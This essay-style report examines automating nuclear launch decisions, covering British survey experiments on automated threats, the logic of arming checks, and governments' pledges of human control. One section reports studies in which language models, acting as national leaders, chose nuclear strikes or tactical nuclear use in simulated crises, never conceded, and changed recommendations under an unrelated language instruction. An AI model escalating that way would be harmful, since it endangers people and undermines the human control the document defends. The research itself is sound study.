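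An automated system would also be an attractive target for hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, in which some groups of players received a secret cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command network. Many of these groups used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of those that had it launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that believed it could disable an automatic response might be more willing to strike first.

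### Testing automated threats on British politicians

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, but a government could also use it to frighten others into giving way. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed country are often hard to believe, since a country that carried them out would risk its own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Automatic launch might have the same effect, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences.

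Schwartz and Horowitz compared ordinary and automated nuclear threats in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used those weapons. In the ordinary version, Russia's normal command would carry out the threat. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

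The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each explicit threat. Those who read the automated version rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

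That version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out this sentence to make the test harder. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Because the sample was small, every member read both explicit threats, in random order.

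| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how likely the politicians thought a nuclear attack was or how much they feared an accident. It made them slightly more willing to back down, by 0.18 points on the 7-point scale. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether each member supported crossing the line, support was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat. Both differences are statistically significant, but 9 percent of 117 is only about ten people, and 0.18 points is 3 percent of the scale's range.

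Oddly, the automated threat worked better even though it was not more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, because nobody can bargain with a computer, the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would make retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

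Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that made them might later face a better-armed opponent.

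The results probably overstate what automation would achieve in a real crisis, because the participants knew for certain that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this. Horowitz and colleagues compare it to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Showing the software to an opponent might also reveal how to defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that public statements and intelligence reports could still make a claim believable enough to matter. But a government could then get some of the benefit by lying about having such a system, so its opponents would have reason to doubt even a true claim.

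## How checking conditions differs from deciding to launch

A warhead's trajectory sensors and a computer that launched missiles on warning would both act on measurements without waiting for a person. But the sensors can only permit or prevent an explosion that someone has already ordered, while the computer would start an attack that nobody had ordered at that time.

### Order AND delivery conditions

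Leaving aside the need for all its parts to work, a US weapon follows the rule

detonation = human order AND delivery conditions

where AND means that both have to be true. An automatic launch decision would change the rule to

detonation = machine output AND delivery conditions

The checks inside a warhead give no protection against a mistaken launch, because the delivery conditions are the same whether or not the launch was a mistake. A missile launched because of a false alarm accelerates, coasts and re-enters like any other, and its warhead arms.

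| Situation | Human order required | Machine output in place of the order |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, which leaders reject | No launch | Explosion |
| Real attack, but leaders choose not to retaliate | No launch | Explosion |
| Real attack, and leaders retaliate | Explosion | Explosion |
| Leaders order a strike although nobody has attacked | Explosion | No launch |
| The missile strays far off course | Dud | Dud |
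| A bomb falls out of a damaged aircraft | No explosion | No explosion |

Few governments would give up their own power to order a launch, so a real system would probably add the machine as an alternative:

detonation = (human order OR machine output) AND delivery conditions

Adding a condition with AND can only reduce the number of situations in which the weapon explodes, while adding an alternative with OR can only increase it. This difference helps classify unfamiliar designs. A computer that blocked a president's order unless sensors confirmed an attack would be a check, however advanced its software, because it could never start a launch. Perimeter is harder to classify because its sensors could give a crew authority to launch, but only after leaders had switched the system on.

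### Duds and wars

When an arming check wrongly prevents detonation, the weapon is a dud. That could matter a great deal in a war, but planners can assign a second warhead to an important target. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and bring nuclear retaliation.

These unequal costs affect how certain a system should be before it acts. Let L be the harm of launching when there is no attack, M the harm of failing to launch when the attack is real, and p the probability that it is real. Launching does less harm on average only if

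p × M > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (L + M)

If a mistaken launch and a failure to launch during a real attack are equally harmful, launching has the lower expected harm only when an attack is more likely than not. If a mistaken launch is 999 times as harmful, the probability of an attack has to exceed 99.9 percent.

Few alarms would pass that test. In the earlier example of a warning system with ten false alarms a year, an alarm had about a 0.1 percent chance of being real with one sensor and a 50 percent chance with two independent sensors. Even a 50 percent chance would justify a launch only if attacking an innocent country were no worse than failing to retaliate. M is also smaller for a country with submarines at sea, because it can still retaliate after the warheads land.

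No sensor can measure L or M. A leader who believes retaliation would only add to the dead would set M at zero and never launch, while another might think that failing to respond would invite further attacks. An engineer programming a launch threshold would have to choose between such views or have someone else choose.

### Measurements and conclusions

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that a program that can recognize a missile being fueled could report this as "fueling" or as "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the program has detected and may lead an analyst to look for more information. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion about the other side's intent, and it might be wrong if the crew is taking part in an exercise.

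An arming check needs only observable physical facts, such as whether the weapon has gained a certain speed. A launch decision also depends on who attacked, whether they meant to, what they will do next and whether a response would end the war or widen it. In 1960, officers doubted the radar warning from Thule partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, a fact the radar could not have detected.

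More sensor data does not always help distinguish a false alarm from an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training scenario of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic exercise produces the same data as a real attack, so someone has to look beyond the data to tell them apart.

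That conclusion depends on where the program gets its data. In 1979 the satellite and radar stations had detected nothing, so a program connected directly to them could have noticed the mismatch, as the officers did. But if the exercise had also simulated the stations' reports, only someone who knew about the exercise could have recognized it.

Arming checks also involve judgement, as the loose limits in the Teak test of 1958 showed. But engineers make this judgement in advance and express it as numbers that other engineers can examine and test.

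### Three thousand trials, or three million

Engineers can shake, drop, heat and freeze an arming sensor thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and they know what it should do each time. The number of trials they need follows from a short calculation. If a device fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Once this chance drops to 5 percent, a failure-free series is good evidence that the true failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

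n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure rate of one in a thousand (10⁻³), n is 2,995, and for one in a million (10⁻⁶), it is 2,995,731. These figures are usually rounded to 3,000 and 3 million. A single failure raises the smaller figure to about 4,700.

Warhead designers meet the one-in-a-million limit of the Walske criteria by combining independent barriers, so they never need three million trials.

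A launch system can miss a real attack or respond to a harmless event. There are no real trials for the first mistake, because no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack. There is far more evidence on the second, but even with 10,000 suspicious events a year, three million failure-free trials would take 300 years, and nearly all of them would come from peacetime. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) observes that data exist on what a missile launch looks like, but that there is fortunately little on how warning systems fail.

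Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of requiring two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, to agree. This resembles the use of two strong links. However, both systems would have to learn about nuclear attacks mainly from simulations, and if the people who wrote the simulations shared a mistaken belief, both systems could learn it.

A computer could generate three million simulated crises fairly quickly, but they would not count as three million trials. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will face, and nobody knows what future nuclear crises will look like. A simulation contains only the surprises its writers thought of, and few writers would have included a false alarm caused by the Moon rising over Norway. Many of the simulated crises would also be variations on one scenario, so a flaw in that scenario could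 affect thousands of results.

It is also often unclear what would count as a failure in a launch decision. A strong link that opens in response to the wrong signal has failed, but experts can disagree about whether a country should have retaliated in a hypothetical crisis.

### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises can still show how a program behaves. Since 2024, researchers have used them to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, acting as national leaders or their advisers.

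*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight invented countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

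GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of all actions. In the situation without a conflict, GPT-3.5 still averaged slightly more than one nuclear attack per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7 percent of the time and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one of them.

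Rivera and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They gave the countries conflicting goals, and they point out that there is no reliable way to test how such models would behave in a real crisis. The models they tested are now old. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training strongly affects the results.

Instructions can make a large difference too. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the simulation without an initial conflict, using a small model called Mistral-7B, and scored each action by how aggressive it was. When they reduced the randomness of the model's answers to almost nothing, the average score fell by 48 percent. When they instead told it to write down de-escalation strategies before each move, the score fell by 57 percent and nuclear attacks stopped.

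Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a careless set-up can exaggerate a model's aggression, but it is weak evidence of safety. Ten simulations without a nuclear attack are still consistent with an attack rate as high as about 26 percent per simulation. They also tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other goals.

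Newer models have not consistently been more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they were going to do, and were allowed to lie.

Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to represent accidents. In 95 percent of the games, both sides sent nuclear signals, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of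 the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

Time pressure seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities and described one leader as unpredictable. A model that followed this instruction was playing a role, and conceding would have lost it the game without saving any real lives.

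In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) studied a much simpler decision. Nine models advised an invented country on the last move of a board game. The country could launch a nuclear weapon and win at once, and its opponent had no way to retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and they told the models that the country's leaders expected to win.

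When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When Touchent added an instruction to carry out all analysis in English, launches rose to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, launches fell to 37 percent. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

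Because launching always won the game and carried no risk, these rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a realistic crisis. Several models also refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, a form of restraint that didn't show up in the game. The effect of language is more informative, because an unrelated instruction changed the recommendation even though the strategic situation was identical in every version.

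*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and gave eight models a fixed list of responses to choose from. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. On average, the models chose one or the other in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the gap may be appropriate.

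When a model was asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. The models ran at a setting that allows random variation, and a lower setting would probably make the answers more consistent. But that would not make them safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

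Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in thousands of answers. Jensen and colleagues count each scenario as one trial, because answers to different versions of the same scenario tend to be similar. The resulting 76 trials support only the conclusion that the model would choose nuclear use less than about 4 percent of the time in scenarios like theirs. The models had to pick from a list of options and could not ask for more information or bargain, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

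GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move in a board game, with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100 percent of runs |
| Payne | A crisis of many turns against another model | Crossed the tactical threshold in 64 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Less than 2 percent of answers about escalation |

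The percentages count different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The design of the test seems to matter at least as much as the model, so none of these figures predicts what GPT-5.2 would do in a real crisis. They do show that its output depends on conditions that a person relying on it might not notice, whereas engineers would reject a strong link that opened in response to the same wrong signal on some days and not on others.

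### A tripwire without intelligence

Automatic launch does not require AI. In principle, engineers could use 1950s technology to connect a few simple sensors to launch equipment, with a fixed rule to launch if the sensors register a nuclear explosion. This system would be simpler than the fuze of a W76-1 warhead, which calculates a new burst height during flight but cannot start a launch.

Hruby and Miller use "AI" to include even systems that follow "if-then" rules written by people, such as aircraft autopilots. By that definition, the tripwire might also count as AI. Rule-based systems work reliably in the conditions their designers foresaw, but can fail badly when no rule covers a situation. Machine-learning systems can handle more varied conditions if they have enough training data, but may fail in a situation unlike anything in that data. Hruby and Miller call automated retaliatory launch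 highly risky and advise against it, but consider AI relatively low-risk when used to make communications more reliable.

Advanced software can also be harmless if its output doesn't trigger anything dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of officers in nuclear command posts using autocomplete to write reports. It describes predictive maintenance, in which a program recommends replacing parts shortly before they fail, as another likely use. Even a very capable maintenance program could not start a launch if its recommendations went only to a mechanic. A more advanced launch computer might make fewer mistakes than the tripwire, but it would still launch automatically.

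### Who is responsible

A warhead's arming check does not change who is responsible for an attack that a president ordered. The president chose to use the weapon, and planners chose its target. Designers and technicians are responsible for whether the check works, and an explosion without an order would be their failure.

Responsibility for a nuclear strike is clearest when someone orders the strike itself. Depp and Scharre argue that launching a nuclear missile is a decision to carry out a nuclear strike, whereas sending a nuclear-armed drone on patrol is not. The person who sends out the drone may only want to warn an opponent or prepare for a later order to strike. If the drone's software then attacked without that order, the patrol order would not be evidence that anyone had chosen to use the weapon.

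Keeping control of a drone also depends on its communications. Depp and Scharre mention a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it in 2017.

Officials who approved and switched on an automatic launch system would be responsible for doing so, but none of them would have judged whether a particular warning was real or how to respond to it. After a mistaken launch, the leader might blame the programmers, who might blame the sensors or the instructions they had received. This is a moral and political argument for having a person decide when a warning arrives, though it does not prove that the person would decide better than the machine.

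### Four objections

Software can discard false readings, identify a missile, recommend a response, launch unless somebody objects, or launch without giving anyone the chance to object. Each step seems only slightly larger than the one before, which is one objection to separating checks from launch decisions. But the effect of human silence changes abruptly when a human in the loop, who must approve a launch, becomes a human on the loop, who can only object to it. Silence then allows a launch instead of preventing it. Nuclear-armed missile defences are harder to classify because people may switch them on for a period of automatic firing.

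A person who gives the order may also contribute very little. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that processes satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader is still in the loop but has no other information on which to base the decision, and automation bias makes it even harder to disagree. If the leader approved every recommendation, the rule that depends on a human order and the rule that depends on machine output would give the same result whenever the machine recommended a launch.

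This objection is largely right, and a signature alone is not a safeguard. Leaders need independent information, enough time and a real option to refuse. Officers rejected the false alarms of 1960, 1979, June 1980 and 1983. But by the calculation used for arming sensors, four correct rejections in four trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 53 percent, even if the cases were independent and typical.

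Others object that a rule set in advance is also a human decision. Leaders could choose it calmly and with expert advice, which is a real advantage over deciding in a few frightened minutes. But they would be approving a launch in response to any events that fit a description, such as "nuclear explosions on our territory and no contact with the government", without knowing what those events would be. A commander carrying out a standing order can notice that it was not meant for the situation at hand, whereas an automatic system would follow its rule whenever the conditions were met. Planners also set a warhead's burst height in advance, but that setting has no effect until someone orders a launch.

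The last objection is that people make mistakes too, as the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly did in 1962. A leader can also order an attack when no sensor has reported anything, and better warning systems would not prevent that.

Although people make mistakes, removing them from the decision would not make a launch on a false alarm less likely. Suppose again that a warning system raises ten false alarms a year. If people wrongly accepted one in a thousand, they would launch by mistake about once a century. If they wrongly accepted one in ten, they would do so about once a year, which would be disastrous, but an automatic system would launch ten times a year. The drawback is that people may also fail to respond to a real attack. A machine that could only block a human order would protect against some human errors, but it might block an order that the president had good reason to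 give.

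## What governments have promised about human control

No treaty forbids governments from automating their launch orders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made promises about human control, but nearly all of these are political statements that a later government could drop. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty.

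The promises sound alike but differ in scope. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the steps to carry it out or the information used to make it.

### How the American wording came about

In 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that governments declare that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire says that he later suggested, while working at the White House, a public statement that the United States would not use AI to decide on nuclear use. Pentagon officials found this odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire thinks the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more pressing worries.

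McGuire expects AI to be very useful for early warning and does not want it kept out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). His concern is with the decision to use nuclear weapons. The review's promise of a human in the loop is broader, as it covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, recalls that Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, but the published documents appeared in a different order. Britain made its promise in June 2022, all three countries submitted a joint paper to the NPT review conference in August, and the American review came out in October.

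The United States then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included the sentence in its own account of the meeting. Vaddi counts the matching sentences as a win by the standards of US-China arms control diplomacy, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The shared sentence is also much narrower than the American one, since it leaves out the steps that inform the decision and those that carry it out.

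### The commitments side by side

The Arms Control Association has collected the texts. The last three columns of the table give a literal reading of each. "Implied" means that a human decision is assumed in the text but not promised.

| State | Date and document | Legal force | Decision | Execution | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, joint working paper for the NPT review conference | Political | Implied | Yes | Yes |
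| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | National policy | Implied, as the president's | Yes | Yes |
| United States | 2024, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statute that states a policy | Implied, as the president's | Yes | No |
| United States | May 2026, report to the NPT review conference | Political | Implied, as the president's | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | June 2022, Defence AI Strategy | National policy | Yes, as "human political control" | Unclear | No |
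| France | 2026, report to the NPT review conference | Political | Recalls the 2022 paper | Recalls the 2022 paper | Recalls the 2022 paper |
| China and the United States | November 2024, accounts of the Biden-Xi meeting | Political | Yes | No | No |
| China | November 2025, white paper on arms control | National policy | Unclear | Yes, for "all relevant weapons systems" | No |
| Russia | 2026, report to the NPT review conference | Political | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
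| India | February 2026, statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Political | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution of December 2024 | Political | Yes, as a principle it supports | No | No |

The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The blueprint repeats the language of the August 2022 paper almost word for word, so Pakistan has accepted the broad version too, although its own statement mentions only decisions.

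Section 1638 is the only entry with the force of law, and it applies only to the United States. In it, Congress declares that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban, and a later Congress could repeal it. But a president cannot repeal it alone, so it is harder to abandon than a sentence in a policy review.

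The Trump administration's report of May 2026 keeps the promise of a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but drops the words "all actions critical to". The change may be only editorial. The old wording required a person in the loop for each critical action, though officials could argue about which actions were critical. The new wording applies "in all cases", but one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

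China insists in its white paper that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The sentence covers military AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. It also might not rule out an automatic launch that China's leaders had approved beforehand, since that launch would arguably be authorized.

India's position has changed slightly. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October the member of parliament Manish Tewari, speaking for India at the UN, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Plegdes* (2026). Misri's statement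 is a promise about India and could cover decisions on deployment or targeting, whereas Tewari's is a principle for all countries and covers only use.

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five recognized powers, so on a strict reading the request does not cover Pakistan itself.

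### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and holds the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it says, the term has no clear definition in international law. It objects for the same reason to "forms and degree of human involvement", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and a list of technical qualities that includes reliability and explainability.

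*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), found little clarity about what states mean by human control. One country may take it to mean a human in the loop, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop.

Russia's own language is also vague. In its report to the 2026 review conference, it states that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, and calls this approach "an immutable constant". It doesn't define "decisive role", just as other governments don't define "meaningful". States usually deal with a vague term by negotiating a definition, and a state that only objects to the term keeps its freedom of action.

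### Israel, North Korea and the UN vote

Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Arms Control Association's collection. The best public evidence of their views is their vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

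A vote against the resolution does not show that a country wants automatic launch. France, Britain and the United States voted no although they had already promised human control, and the resolution's preamble takes note of their earlier statements. The votes of Israel and North Korea therefore show little except that they were unwilling to accept this text.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most of the promises. It "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they put this into practice. However, General Assembly resolutions of this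 kind are not binding.

The American delegation explained its opposition to a separate resolution on military AI by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook. That explanation does not fit France and Britain, which were not among the five opponents of the military AI resolution. They seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text, perhaps because it links human control to disarmament or asks them to describe their systems.

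India's abstention is also hard to reconcile with its own statements. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same basic conviction in the resolution and in India's February statement. India apparently accepts the principle but not the resolution's way of imposing it.

The general resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of its kind. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the talks inconclusive. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

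At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, blames the five recognized nuclear powers, which forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that a UN committee noted the failure in an October resolution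 that 150 countries supported.

The American and Russian promises of 2026 therefore remain separate national statements, because no conference document made them a common rule. The main dispute, in Kimball's account, was over disarmament, so the conference's failure is not evidence that the five powers disagree about human control.

The US had also tried earlier to spread the promise through a political declaration on military AI. The State Department's 2023 draft included the 2022 language on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but Kimball points out that the version now in circulation omits it.

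### Three test cases

Applying the promises to particular machines shows how much the differences in wording matter.

Read literally, the 2022 wording would rule out trajectory sensing, missile guidance and every automatic fuze. For example, one of the automatic arming checks inside a warhead, the trajectory strong link, opens in flight with no human in the loop. That step is critical to executing the president's decision because the warhead cannot explode without it.

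The three governments cannot have meant this, since all of them rely on ballistic missiles. They may regard execution as finished when the missile leaves, or count the people who ordered the launch as in the loop for everything that follows. The published wording does not make clear which, and Su and colleagues confirm that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. Section 1638 avoids the problem because it requires human actions in execution but not at every step, so turning the launch keys would be enough. Promises that cover only the decision, such as the Biden-Xi sentence, do not apply to arming checks.

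Suppose software reads the warning data, discards seventeen of twenty possible responses and writes a one-page recommendation offering the remaining three. The president reads the page and picks one. Although the software eliminated most of the choices before the president saw any of them, a human made the decision, so the Biden-Xi sentence and India's statements allow this. Section 1638, which does not mention information, also allows it.

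Only the wording about "informing" applies to this case, and it calls for a person in the process that produces the advice. An officer who forwards the page without reading it would satisfy that wording. None of the texts sets a minimum for how much time, knowledge or independent evidence the officer must have.

Human control is becoming a practical question. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to" the command's mission. He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data. That is still some way from advising a president, but the information behind a decision starts with this kind of analysis.

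The third case is a version of Perimeter with no crew. Leaders switch it on in a crisis and are then killed. Its sensors detect nuclear explosions, and it launches the missiles. A government could argue that this keeps "human control over the decision", because the leaders made the decision by switching the system on. The Biden-Xi sentence does not specify when humans must exercise control, so it does not rule out this argument, even if the argument is a poor one.

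Wording that covers the execution of a decision addresses an automatic launch system much better. Even if switching on the system counts as the president's decision, no person helps carry it out, which conflicts with both the 2022 wording and section 1638. Putting a crew back in the bunker would remove much of the conflict, even if the crew only followed a checklist.

Some of the promises also apply only to systems that use AI. Section 1638 concerns only "artificial intelligence efforts", so it might not cover a few sensors wired to launch equipment under a fixed rule. The General Assembly's call for published doctrines is also limited to AI, though its main demand covers all nuclear command systems. Britain's promise is better drafted in this respect because it applies "regardless of any use of AI".

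Britain also promises human political control "at all times". Each of its submarines has a letter from the prime minister for use if the political leaders are dead, and people still have to read it and carry it out. Russia's promise includes oversight by its highest leaders, but its Perimeter system exists for when they can no longer provide it.

### Why nobody can check

Arms control agreements have mostly limited objects that the other side can count. Kimball, for example, proposes that the five recognized nuclear powers freeze the number of long-range launchers they have. By his count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each and China has about 550. He expects that each country could verify a freeze with its own satellites and other intelligence. Satellites cannot verify human control in the same way, because it depends on software, procedures and habits.

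Even an inspector inside a command post would struggle to tell a system with a human in the loop, who must approve a launch, from one with a human on the loop, who can only stop it, because both behave the same way as long as the person approves. The inspector would have to run a drill in which the person did nothing and see whether the launch went ahead. The host could still change a setting after the inspector left, and the drill would not show whether an officer who had doubts in a real crisis would feel free to act on them.

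Governments have good reasons to refuse such visits anyway. Showing the software might reveal how to attack it, and Vaddi calls how each military is integrating AI "a well-kept secret". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. A country without an automatic launch system would struggle to prove it. Forty years after Perimeter entered service, outsiders still have to rely on a few people's memories to judge what its crew could decide.

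A promise that other countries cannot verify may still have some effect at home. Officials who oppose automation can cite it, and a legislature can ask whether a new system complies. Governments also have a strong reason to keep the promise, because a mistaken launch would invite retaliation. That reason is weakest when leaders fear that an attack will kill them before they can respond, which is also when the promise would matter most.

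### Fail-safe reviews

A government can conduct a fail-safe review of its nuclear weapons without anyone else's cooperation. The review checks whether the protections against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use still work, and whether new threats have bypassed them. Berghofer (2025) found in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a European Leadership Network paper, that only the United States is known to have done this comprehensively. It has conducted two such reviews, using reviewers who had access to secrets but did not belong to the nuclear forces.

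The first American review ran from 1990 to 1992. Berghofer credits it with at least one concrete result, the coded control devices that the Navy added to its Trident missile system in the late 1990s. These devices closed a gap in control over submarine crews. Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by October of that year his administration had said nothing in public about the findings.

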